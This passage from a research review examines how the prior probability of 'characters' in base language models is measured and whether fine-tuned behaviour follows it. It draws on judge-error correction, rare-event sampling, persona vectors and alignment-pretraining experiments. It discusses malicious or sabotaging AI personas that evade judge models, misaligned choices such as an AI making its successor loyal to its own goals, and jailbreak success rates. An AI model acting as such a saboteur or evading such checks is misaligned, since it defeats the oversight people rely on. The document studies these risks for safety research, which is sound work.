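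Developers may also add instruction data, meaning example requests with good responses, before they release a base model, often in a late stage of pretraining called mid-training. According to a commenter's quotation from the developers' report, Qwen2's pretraining data included "high-quality multi-task instruction data" as well as text generated by earlier Qwen models. Researchers can look for the effect of such data in public intermediate checkpoints. Šekrst sampled OLMo 2 at 24 points in the main stage of pretraining and eight in the later stage. If a character suddenly became common in the later stage, the data added there would be the likely cause. Researchers should still measure the prior at the checkpoint where fine-tuning starts, and use the earlier checkpoints to explain where it came from.

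Base models also tend to keep writing after the Assistant's reply, adding the user's next message or a narrator's comment, which a judge model could attribute to the Assistant. Stopping the sample at the next speaker's label removes most of these errors. A judge can look for changes of speaker within a reply, but discarding every reply that has one could introduce a bias, because they may be more common with some characters than others. Researchers should report how many replies they discarded from each frame and check whether including them changes the shares.

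Chat templates cause a different problem. They use special tokens to mark where each turn begins and ends, and a base model may never have learned what these tokens mean. Kissane and colleagues found that the small Qwen base model handled its template well, while Gemma 2 9B mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense. They got usable replies from Gemma by adding colons and changing the speaker's label from "model" to "assistant", but the new label could also change which characters the model produces. Researchers can test a template by asking harmless questions first and reject it if the answers aren't relevant. Those who intend to fine-tune the model themselves can avoid the problem by using plain-text labels for both the measurement and the training.

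### When an average over frames is defensible

An average over frames has the form

$$P(\text{character}) = \sum_f w_f \, P(\text{character} \mid f),$$

where $w_f$ is the weight given to frame $f$ and the weights add up to one. The difficulty is that nothing in the base model determines the weights for this purpose. They could follow the proportions of news, fiction and dialogue in the pretraining data, but fine-tuning examples don't arrive in those proportions. They nearly always have a single layout.

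Averaging is reasonable when the frames differ only in details that the researchers consider arbitrary. If three wordings of the sentence introducing an AI give a character 3%, 4% and 5%, then 4% is a fair summary, as long as the range appears with it. Researchers should report the values separately when the frames differ in who is speaking, whether the speaker is an AI, or whether the text already hints at bad behaviour, and also when frames that look equivalent give very different results. The average of Pythia's two refusal rates would be about 57%, which doesn't describe the result for either prompt.

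The prior measured in the fine-tuning layout matters most, because what a model learns in one layout may not carry over to another. In Šekrst's plain frame, the finished OLMo assistant claimed to be conscious in 8% of completions with its chat template and 32% without it, which is close to the base model's 30%. A forecast for another layout would need that layout's own prior and an estimate of how much the training carries over.

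Averaging priors across frames before updating on the fine-tuning data can also distort a forecast. Suppose a malicious character has a prior of 1% in one frame and 50% in another, and the data multiply its odds by ten in both. Under strict conditioning, its probability rises to 9% in the first frame and 91% in the second. A researcher who started from the average prior of 25.5% would predict 77% for both.

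## Scoring how probable a character is

Once researchers have chosen a frame, sampled speakers from it and listed the candidate characters, they need to estimate how probable each one is. How accurate the estimates must be depends on the forecast. Rough estimates may be enough to predict when a rare character overtakes a common one, but predicting the ratio between two characters that fit the training data equally well requires precise estimates.

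### Counting samples

The simplest score for a character is its share of the sampled speakers, which estimates its prior probability. A judge model reads each speaker's answers and assigns the speaker to a character. If the judge labels 20 of 1,000 speakers as malicious, the estimate is 2%. The 95% confidence interval, which accounts for sampling error, is about 1.2% to 3.1%.

The precision of a count depends almost entirely on how many cases turn up. With $k$ cases, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{k}$ of the estimate, so 100 cases give an error of about 10%. Finding 100 cases takes about 10,000 samples if the character's probability is 1%, and a million if it is 0.01%.

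This is good enough for fairly common characters. With the priors from the invented medical example, a thousand samples would contain about 40 ignorant speakers and 10 malicious ones, and the 95% interval for the ratio of ignorant to malicious would be between 2 and 8. With 10,000 samples, it would narrow to between 3.2 and 5.0. These intervals assume independent samples, so ten answers from one saved speaker count as one sample.

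If a character has probability $p$, the chance that it never appears in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$, which falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. Zero cases in 10,000 samples therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the prior is below about 0.03%. We can't tell from the count whether it is one in 10,000 or one in a billion. In the earlier example, where each training reply was 20% more probable under the rarer character, it would take about 63 training examples to make up that difference.

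### Mistakes by the judge

All of this assumes that the judge labels every speaker correctly. Let $\theta$ be a character's true share, $r$ the fraction of its speakers that the judge recognises, and $f$ the fraction of other speakers that the judge wrongly assigns to it. The judge then reports a share of

$$p_{\text{reported}} = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

The table shows the effect for a judge that recognises 90% of malicious speakers and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

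| True share of malicious speakers | Share the judge reports | Flagged speakers who really are malicious |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% | 91% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 1% |

In the last two rows, the judge's estimate mostly reflects its own mistakes. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a paper on content moderation, derives the relative error as roughly $f/\theta - (1-r+f)$. When $\theta$ is small, the first term dominates, so avoiding false positives matters more than catching every case.

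If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for the true share:

$$\theta = \frac{p_{\text{reported}} - f}{r - f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to judge models. The correction works well for common characters, but for rare ones it needs an extremely accurate value of $f$. Suppose the true share is 0.1%, and people check the judge on 1,000 harmless speakers and find ten false alarms. The 95% interval for $f$ is then about 0.5% to 1.8%, which gives a corrected share anywhere from below zero to about 0.7%.

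*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected share and a way to choose hand-labelled examples that narrows it. For a rare character, most of those examples should presumably be speakers who are not that character, since false alarms cause most of the error. A weak judge also makes the correction less stable. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance grows as $1/(r-f)^2$, so a judge with $r - f = 0.3$ gives about three times the standard error of the one in the table. The same paper warns against measuring a judge's error rates on one model and using them to correct its labels for another. Researchers could easily make this mistake by testing the judge on a chat model's tidy answers and then applying it to a base model's rambling ones.

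It may be easier to have people read everything the judge flags. With a true share of 0.1%, the judge in the table would flag about 109 of 10,000 speakers, few enough for a person to read, and nine of them would be malicious. This removes the false alarms but not the misses, and a judge would tend to miss a saboteur who behaves well in most situations. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge model caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns in the conversations of AI agents that handle transactions. The paper argues that a reported rate of zero from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless people have checked some of the conversations independently. If a check showed that the judge recognised 20% of malicious speakers, finding none in 10,000 would mean a share below 0.15% instead of 0.03%.

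### The probability of a fixed text

A base model also gives an exact probability for any text that a researcher writes. The log-probability of a reply $y$ is the sum over its tokens,

$$\log P(y \mid \text{frame}) = \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid \text{frame}, y_1 \ldots y_{i-1}).$$

Researchers could write a reply typical of a malicious character and compute this sum for it. They wouldn't need a judge or any samples, and the method works however small the probability is. But the result is the probability of one exact text, which can be very different from the probability of the character.

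Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this kind of score to study how often models give dangerous instructions. One of their measures was the probability of a single fixed sentence about making chlorine gas. They point out that the sentence would be just as dangerous with its ingredients in the opposite order, but the score would not count that version. There are even more ways to express a character than to write a recipe. The total probability of a behaviour is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would count as examples, and any one text may contribute only a tiny part of it.

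Length also distorts the comparison. If a model gives each token a probability of one quarter on average, ten extra tokens make a text about a million times less probable. Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens makes long and short texts more comparable, but the average is no longer the log-probability of the text. Style also affects the score. In a forum thread full of slang, a helpful reply in formal English may score lower than a nasty one in slang only because of its style.

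Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing texts that differ only in the trait. After a question about selling a faulty car, they might score "My advice is to mention the fault" and "My advice is to conceal the fault". These have nearly the same length and style, but "conceal" is a rarer word than "mention", so several pairs would be better than one. Researchers can also use a multiple-choice question that the model answers with A or B. Asking it again with the options swapped cancels any preference for a letter. Jones and colleagues used two-option questions to measure tendencies such as power-seeking, but they caution that the answers might not reflect behaviour on open-ended prompts.

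Dividing the difference between two natural log-probabilities by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts it into bits of evidence. If two texts have log-probabilities of −42.0 and −46.6, the difference is 4.6, or about 6.6 bits. Each bit doubles the odds, so the first text is about 100 times as probable as the second.

These are odds between replies. To convert them into odds between characters, researchers need to know how often each character gives each reply. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 1% to "conceal" and 99% to "mention". If a malicious speaker would say "conceal" 50% of the time and an honest one 0.5% of the time, the implied share of malicious speakers is about 1%. But if an honest speaker would say it 1% of the time, that share falls to zero. A small error in the rate for the common character can therefore make the rare one seem absent, as it can with a fallible judge. Researchers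 could estimate both rates by adding a description of each character to the frame and scoring the replies again, provided the model interprets the descriptions as intended.

The probability of "The assistant secretly wanted to harm its users" is the probability that a narrator writes it at that point, so it would be a mistake to treat it as the probability of the behaviour. Narrators tend to mention traits that matter to the plot, and may leave out honesty because readers assume it. A deceptive assistant would probably describe itself as helpful. So a base model could give the sentence a high probability in science fiction, where the assistant may turn out to be harmless, and a low one in a plain dialogue where the assistant gives harmful advice.

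### Finding rare characters with importance sampling

If counting would take millions of samples, researchers can draw from a different distribution, $q$, in which the rare event is common. They then correct for the change by weighting each sample by the ratio of its original probability to its new one:

$$P(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[y \text{ shows the event}]\right].$$

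This is importance sampling. Suppose a base model gives malicious replies 0.01% of the time, and 20% of the time when researchers add a description of a malicious assistant to the frame. If every malicious reply is 2,000 times as probable with the description as without it, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. A thousand samples with the description would contain about 200 malicious replies, whose weights add up to 0.1. Dividing by the thousand samples gives an estimate of 0.01%. Finding 200 malicious replies without the description would take about two million samples.

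The method goes wrong if the new distribution misses some of the ways the event can happen. Suppose half of the malicious replies in the original frame are polite sabotage, but the description mostly produces open villains and leads to polite sabotage only once in 100,000 samples. A run of 1,000 samples will usually give an estimate of 0.005%, half the true value. About one run in 100 will include a polite saboteur, whose large weight raises the estimate to about 0.5%, 50 times the true value. The average over many runs is correct, but a researcher who does only one run has no sign that anything is missing.

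Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on events whose true probability they could measure by brute force. They fed strings of randomly chosen tokens, such as fragments of Python code or words in capitals, to small language models with one, two or four layers. The rare event was one particular token being the model's top prediction for the next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs and chose target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to find most of these events by ordinary sampling.

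The two importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that made the target token more likely. Other methods extrapolated from the network's internal activity without finding any example of the event. The better of these split the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, treated the parts as independent, and combined each first part with every second part. In principle, this turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by this extrapolation method. A simpler extrapolation, which fitted a bell curve, was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token.

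Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation deserves more work, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an example of the event. But each event they studied was a single output token, and only the input was random. Measuring a character prior instead requires a fixed frame and random replies that may be hundreds of tokens long.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, came closer to this. They estimated how often each of five chat models would comply with each of 313 harmful requests at temperature 1. For $q$ they used the same models with their internal activity shifted away from refusal. In most cases, estimates from 1,000 samples of the shifted models agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall. The approach also worked for sycophancy and for making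 up facts, and the gain was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer. However, they left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary samples was harmful, and some of their estimates, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$, are far too small for 10,000 samples to check.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of much rarer events. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and penalised the copy for differing too much from the original. They tested this on GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with about 2.6 billion parameters, using more than 300 events with independently obtained reference probabilities. For events with probabilities below $10^{-7}$ that involved the presence of certain tokens, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even when the training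 of the copy was counted. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

An error of that size is acceptable for predicting roughly when a rare character would overtake a common one, but too large for predicting a ratio of 4 to 1. The probability of a character may also be harder to estimate than that of a token. Yang and colleagues point out that the weight of a sample is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the altered model makes each token of a 500-token reply 1% more probable, the whole reply becomes about 145 times as probable. Their method also needs a smooth score to guide the training, and it is not obvious how to define one for a well-mannered saboteur.

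*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026) avoids altering the model. Its method keeps a collection of unfinished texts, each weighted by its share of the total probability. The base model extends every text, then the method sorts the texts into groups and draws new copies from each group, adjusting the weights. This lets researchers spend more effort on texts that seem to be heading towards the event. The paper proves that these steps do not change the expected estimate. Researchers would still need a way to recognise promising texts, which is easy if a speaker becomes steadily ruder but hard if a saboteur gives no hint until the last line.

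### Extrapolating across prompts

Jones and colleagues' main result concerns how a behaviour's elicitation probability varies between prompts. This is the chance that a sampled reply to a given prompt shows the behaviour. They use the largest probabilities in a small set of prompts to predict the largest in a much bigger set.

The prediction relies on $-\log(-\log Q(n))$ rising linearly with $\log n$ in the tail, where $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. Suppose one prompt in 10 exceeds $10^{-6}$ and one in 100 exceeds $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −6 to −4, and should shrink by a third again with every further tenfold increase in $n$. One prompt in 1,000 would then exceed about 0.2%, and one in 10,000 about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest values in their small set.

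They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both on requests about dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most tests, this was the probability of one fixed sentence. The predictions were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, with an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Because the line depends on only ten prompts, an unlucky set can make it inaccurate.

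After measuring how probable a malicious assistant is in 1,000 versions of a frame, researchers could use this method to predict how probable it would be in the worst of 100,000. The method can't improve the estimate for any single frame, and the prediction depends on how they produced the versions. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make this dependence explicit in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by treating the probability of a rare behaviour as a property of the model together with a stated distribution of prompts. Their estimates of how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers varied a great deal with the distribution.

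### Directions inside the network

Researchers can also look for a character in the network's internal activity. A persona vector is the average activity when a model expresses a trait minus the average when it expresses the opposite. Researchers can steer the model by adding a multiple of this vector to its activity while it generates text, which usually makes the trait stronger.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3 7B. To bring out each trait, they gave the model a description of a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do in some situation. A judge model kept only coherent answers that showed the trait.

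Working vectors could be extracted after 0.22% of pretraining, though humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean the same direction), but they could still steer the finished chat model. Results were broadly similar on Apertus-8B, a model from a different developer, from its earliest available checkpoint, at 1.4% of pretraining. This is good evidence for the PSM's claim that the ingredients of characters exist before post-training.

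*The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, gives similar evidence about the Assistant. The researchers ran base Gemma 2 27B on role-play answers written by its chat version and found that the main directions distinguishing the roles were nearly identical in the two models. When they steered base models towards the Assistant, along the axis taken from chat models, the models produced more therapists and consultants and far fewer speakers with a religious purpose.

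Neither result shows how probable any character is. A persona vector is the difference between two averages, each computed from text that researchers elicited. If they collect 100 evil answers and 100 harmless ones, the vector doesn't show how often the model would have given either kind without being asked. Similarly, Gemma's ability to distinguish roles in text it reads doesn't show how often it would write as each of them.

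The effect of steering doesn't directly measure a trait's probability either, because it depends on the strength of the steering vector as well as the trait's initial probability. Suppose steering multiplies the odds of a trait by 20. A trait that starts at 1% rises to about 17%, while one that starts at 0.01% rises to only 0.2%. A stronger vector could also raise the second trait to 17%, so the increase alone isn't enough to work out how probable the trait was before steering.

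Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that how often the model expressed a trait when prompted did not seem to track how well the trait's vector steered the model towards it. Vectors from checkpoints that rarely expressed the trait could work as well as those from later checkpoints. The same evil vector raised the evil score by 21.5 points out of 100 in dialogues, 11.2 in descriptions and 6.7 in narration, from unsteered scores between 1 and 2. Steering towards evil also worked better after OLMo-3 had been fine-tuned on example replies. They attribute this to evil being easier to extract from models that follow instructions, not to a real change in the trait.

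Internal activity could still help to judge each sampled speaker. A classifier like the one Andreas used on his toy encyclopedia might detect a saboteur whose words look harmless. Researchers would still get the probability by counting speakers, and they would have to measure the classifier's false alarms, as with any other judge.

### Checks on an estimate

Researchers can check a method for rare characters on more common ones first. If a character has a prior of about 1%, counting and importance sampling should both be able to estimate it, and their intervals should overlap. Agreement is less reassuring if both methods use the same judge, since they would share its mistakes. A sensible minimum is to compare the judge with human ratings and with a second judge from another developer, as Moskvoretskii and colleagues did with their main judge.

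The estimate should also stay roughly the same when the prompt is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Qwen2.5-7B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was 0.02%, but it rose to 45% for the most harmful rewrite, which asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". This is the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewrite would change the probability less, but they report shifts of several orders of magnitude for other requests too. Before measuring a prior, researchers could write about 20 versions of the frame and publish them. If the malicious character's share varies by a factor of 100 between versions, they can't use the value from one version to predict a ratio of 4 to 1, however narrow its confidence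 interval.

The most demanding check uses a model whose characters are known. Researchers could train a small model on documents by four invented authors, who write 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% of the text. They could then ask colleagues who don't know these percentages to estimate them. Andreas's encyclopedia was an easy case, because his author types were equally common and a simple rule could classify most articles. A harder version would include authors who differ only in certain situations and would use a judge that sometimes makes mistakes.

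The small model might learn the wrong proportions, which would make a good method look bad. To tell the model's errors from the method's, researchers could give each author a hidden habit that a program can detect with certainty. They could then count these habits in several million samples to find how often the model actually writes as each author, and compare their estimates with those frequencies. If a method recovers the 0.9% author but not the 0.1% one, they would have a rough idea of how far to trust it on a real base model, where the characters are probably harder to tell apart.

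## Whether fine-tuned behaviour has followed the prior

A direct test would measure the character prior in a base model, use it to forecast how the model will behave after fine-tuning, then fine-tune the model and check the forecast. Experiments so far have done only part of this. Some researchers changed the prior by adding text to the pretraining data. Others left the choice of character open, or looked for regularities among models they had already fine-tuned.

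### Adding documents about AI to pretraining

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) changed the character prior and measured something similar, which they call the "alignment prior". This is how likely a base model is to behave in aligned or misaligned ways once a prompt has given it a persona. It differs from a character prior mainly in counting behaviours instead of characters.

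The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they replaced documents about AI and hostile machines, about 9% of the pretraining data, with other documents. They trained the rest on ordinary text plus synthetic articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and makes either the aligned or the misaligned choice. Some of these models received about 5.5 billion tokens of the synthetic documents, spread throughout training. Others received only 500 million, either during mid-training (the last 9% of training) or in a short extra stage afterwards.

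To measure the prior, they told each base model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor chooses whether the successor will be loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. They averaged the results over four wordings and both orders of the options. Every model then received the same post-training, on about 2.15 million conversations and then about 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies.

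The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action on the 2,671 questions for which Tice and colleagues had generated matching documents. The post-trained models had the system prompt "You are an AI assistant." The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the factor by which the odds of the misaligned action changed.

| Text about AI in the training data | Base model | After post-training | Change in odds |
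|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 41.0% | × 0.86 |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 31.4% | × 1.0 |
| Misaligned AI added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | × 0.35 |
| Misaligned AI added in mid-training | 67.2% | 46.8% | × 0.43 |
| Misaligned AI added after mid-training | 73.5% | 47.5% | × 0.33 |
| Aligned AI added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | × 1.4 |
| Aligned AI added in mid-training | 6.0% | 20.2% | × 4.0 |
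| Aligned AI added after mid-training | 0.9% | 14.4% | × 19 |

In the base models, documents added late in training had a larger effect than documents spread throughout it, even though there were only about a tenth as many late documents. After post-training, this was no longer true of the aligned documents. The model trained on them throughout had the lowest rate, but the difference between it and the model trained on them late is within the margin of error.

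### Whether the order of the base models survived

Of the 28 pairs of models in the table, 24 kept the same order after post-training, and the final ranking is the same under all four system prompts that Tice and colleagues tried. Someone who knew only the base models' rates could have predicted that the three models trained on aligned documents would end up the least misaligned.

The big exception is the model trained on text about misaligned AI throughout training. Before post-training it was more misaligned than the model trained on ordinary text, but afterwards it was less misaligned, at 27% compared with 41%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. A defender of the PSM could explain this through likelihood. If a model represents a misaligned AI clearly, the helpful replies in post-training are stronger evidence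 against that character. That's plausible, but it means that a forecast based on the prior alone would have been wrong.

The results on the remaining 1,503 questions are harder to explain. These questions came from textbooks, and Tice and colleagues generated no documents to match them. The base model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 39.6% of the time, and the one trained with misaligned documents throughout chose it 40.1% of the time. After identical post-training, the rates were 39% and 19% respectively, a difference of 20 percentage points. Different mixtures of characters can produce the same average, as in the earlier example of rude replies, so the two models may only have appeared to have the same prior. To find out, researchers would need longer answers than a choice between two letters.

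Strict conditioning also implies that the last column of the table should be roughly constant. If "aligned AI" and "misaligned AI" were the same two characters in each model, the evidence, which was the same for all eight models, would multiply their odds by the same factor. But the factors range from 0.33 to 19, because post-training brought the models' rates closer together. Tice and colleagues think the lowest rates rose because the safety examples in post-training concerned harmful requests and toxic language, while their own documents concerned deception and power-seeking. Under strict conditioning, however, irrelevant examples should not change the odds. The pattern looks more like forgetting, since the model that was trained on its aligned documents last had the lowest rate before post-training and the largest change in odds.

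This calculation treats the rate of misaligned choices as the share of a misaligned character, which may be wrong. If a post-trained model misreads about one question in eight, even a perfectly well-meaning character would score around 12%, and the large factors for the aligned models would mean little. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so the 50.8% in the table could result from either confusion or malice.

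It is also unclear how much of a character the documents changed. The aligned documents lowered the rate on the textbook questions from 40% to 6%, so their effect went beyond the situations they described. However, they barely changed the base models' scores on a standard test of five broad personality traits, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as narcissism. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction about friendly AI companions, which helped much less than documents about high-stakes decisions. The documents may have changed what the models expect an AI to do in a certain kind of dilemma more than they changed the probability of a whole character.

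Tice and colleagues also tested whether their aligned documents would protect a model from emergent misalignment, and they did not. Under the PSM, a lower prior for misaligned characters should make them harder to select, but the effect could have been too small to see by the end of fine-tuning. By the odds formula, making a rare character a hundred times less probable may only double the number of examples needed to select it, and that difference could disappear if the narrow fine-tuning used thousands of examples. Comparing the models after the first few dozen examples would be more informative.

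Each training run took about 20,000 GPU hours, so Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each mix of data, and chance may account for some of the reversals. The rate for the model trained on misaligned documents throughout fell sharply at the start of mid-training, although the proportion of such documents had not changed. The team found no obvious configuration error to explain the drop. Their post-training also included no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which leading developers now use heavily.

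### Inserting a persona into pretraining

Minder and colleagues also changed the prior, but they added the voice of a particular character instead of descriptions of how AI systems behave. They gave a language model a constitution (a written list of values) and had it comment in the first person on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Half of this text came from harmful documents and half from a random sample of harmless ones. Each comment appears at a random point within its document, after a special marker for the assistant, and cites any relevant articles of the constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text.

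The experiment used models with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens. The comments appeared throughout one model's pretraining data, only in the final stage of another's, and not at all in the control's. All the models then had the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, in which the generator had written the Assistant's replies in the voice of the inserted character.

On a set of moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the model trained on the comments throughout chose the risky action about 18 percentage points less often than the control. The model trained on them late did no better than the control. Minder and colleagues also worked out which values the models' choices favoured. Truthfulness and justice ranked first for models trained on the comments from the start, while learning and creativity ranked first for the others. Late comments were still enough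 to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals.

Tice and colleagues, by contrast, got large and fairly lasting effects from documents added at the end. Differences between the tests may explain this. Tice and colleagues asked about the kind of dilemma their documents described, whereas Minder and colleagues tested values in unfamiliar situations. Late text might teach a model how an AI answers certain questions, while a character that applies its values to new situations might take longer to form. Neither experiment separates these two kinds of learning.

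The best evidence for selection comes from changing the fine-tuning. When Minder and colleagues replaced the rewritten replies with the original ones from the datasets, the inserted values no longer showed up in the dilemmas. The control did not acquire those values either, even though it was fine-tuned on the rewritten replies. The values therefore appeared only when the model had both a character from pretraining and fine-tuning data that pointed to it. This would be expected if the character supplies the prior and the data supply the likelihood, but also if models simply relearn faster what they have practised before.

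They also tested whether a model that adopted the character would show one of its habits that was absent from the fine-tuning data. They removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a given article of the constitution, trained the model on the rest, and asked questions that called for that article. On average, the model trained on the comments throughout pretraining cited the article at 21% of the usual rate. The control, which had never seen the article, did not cite it at all. *Story Imprinting* found that habits pass to the Assistant from characters in fine-tuning data, whereas here the habit came from pretraining. Still, one might expect a model that had selected the whole character to keep most of the habit, because the remaining conversations contained little evidence against it.

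After further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching, every model did worse on the dilemmas and on questions about the constitution, but those trained on the comments from the start still did best. Resistance to jailbreaks weakened much more. The success rate for one set of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought it back to about 2%.

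These comparisons are between post-trained models, so they do not show how probable the inserted character was in each base model. That probability would matter a great deal for the early and late versions, which were trained on the same comments. If the character was more probable in the late version before post-training, as aligned behaviour was in Tice and colleagues' late versions, the prior would have wrongly predicted which version showed the character more after post-training.

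Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining". Their experiment does not justify such a general claim, because they used one kind of supervised fine-tuning, one run per model and no reinforcement learning. However, the advantage over the control on the dilemmas grew from about 2 points in a smaller model to 18 in the larger one, which makes it less likely that the effect is limited to small models.

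### Removing the AI identity without naming a replacement

One can also train a model against its usual character and see what replaces it. *What am I, if not an AI?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such an experiment on Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The author asked the models about 200 questions about their identity and used reinforcement learning to reward answers that did not identify the speaker as an AI. The reward did not specify a replacement identity, human or otherwise.

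When asked what it was, Mistral nearly always described itself as a Catholic American woman, often called Maria and usually an immigrant or the child of immigrants. At higher temperatures her name and country of origin varied, but she was still Catholic. Llama described itself as a different person each time, usually a rural, working-class American with an outdoor life. When asked less direct questions, such as what an ordinary day looks like, Llama consistently described the life of a park ranger called Emily.

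The models' answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the author asked what the model was, given that it was not human, Mistral answered as a house cat and Llama as various wild animals. When the question assumed that the speaker was artificial but not an AI, Llama answered as a cyborg with a life story that explained its implants. When asked what kind of artificial being it was, Llama usually described a female android, while Mistral contradicted the premise and still answered as Maria.

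The ideal version of this experiment would reveal the leftover part of the prior. If training did nothing except rule out the AI, each remaining character $k$ would have the probability

$$P_{\text{new}}(k) = \frac{P(k)}{1 - P(\text{AI})}.$$

Suppose a model claims to be an AI 98% of the time, a park ranger 1.2% of the time and a teacher 0.8% of the time. If training eliminated the AI claim but preserved the ratio between the other two, the model would claim to be a ranger 60% of the time and a teacher 40%. A researcher could test this by counting the identities before and after training.

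The author did not report such a count and so only assumed the prior. The assumption is weaker because the author started from instruct models, which their developers had already trained to be helpful, polite and explicit about being an AI. This training may also have changed the relative probabilities of all the human characters. Marks and colleagues' coin-flip experiment showed that post-training can alter a model's predictions even for text that is not the Assistant's. Maria may therefore be the human character closest to Mistral's Assistant rather than the most common speaker in its base model. Sampling the base versions of both models with the same questions would help distinguish these explanations.

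The reward also favoured some characters over others. Avoiding an AI identity accounted for only 60% of it, and the rest came from a judge model's scores for how engaging and coherent the answers were. One commenter objected that this selects whatever the judge rates as engaging. The author agreed that the judge's scores were partly why the answers read like autobiographies, but explained that without them the models converged on flat denials. Reinforcement learning can also magnify small initial differences, because an identity that scores well early is sampled more often and then reinforced more. Mistral's single character could have resulted from this, and another commenter recommended repeating the training to see whether the same character emerged.

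The models' opinions also changed, although the training did not target them. On 35 questions about politics and society, both models became more direct and, on most topics, more progressive. It would fit the PSM if the models had acquired the characters' opinions along with their identities, but someone who knew only that the characters were Catholic or rural and working-class might well have predicted the opposite shift. The models may instead have had these leanings already and expressed them once they stopped giving an AI's neutral answers.

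A commenter asked whether such people are common among the characters in the training text, or whether the persona explanation would have fitted any result. The commenter then tried Talkie, a model trained on text from before modern AI, and it described itself as a lawyer or a physician. This suggests that the pretraining text affects the default identity, though an informal trial of one model is weak evidence.

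### Predicting one trait rate from another

Several researchers have found that fine-tuned behaviour is fairly predictable, which might seem to favour the PSM. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, the rate of a trait in the domain used for training predicts its rate in other domains. The relationship is linear after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If $p_{\text{trained}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the rates in the two domains, then

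$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the pair of domains. With invented values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.8$, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe cooking advice about 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the cooking rate would rise to about 62%.

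The lines fitted well, with $R^2$ of at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs of domains in the main analysis. In a harder test, where the line was fitted to four models and used to predict the fifth, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Changing the weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameters, altered the slope by at most 0.13 in the model tested most thoroughly.

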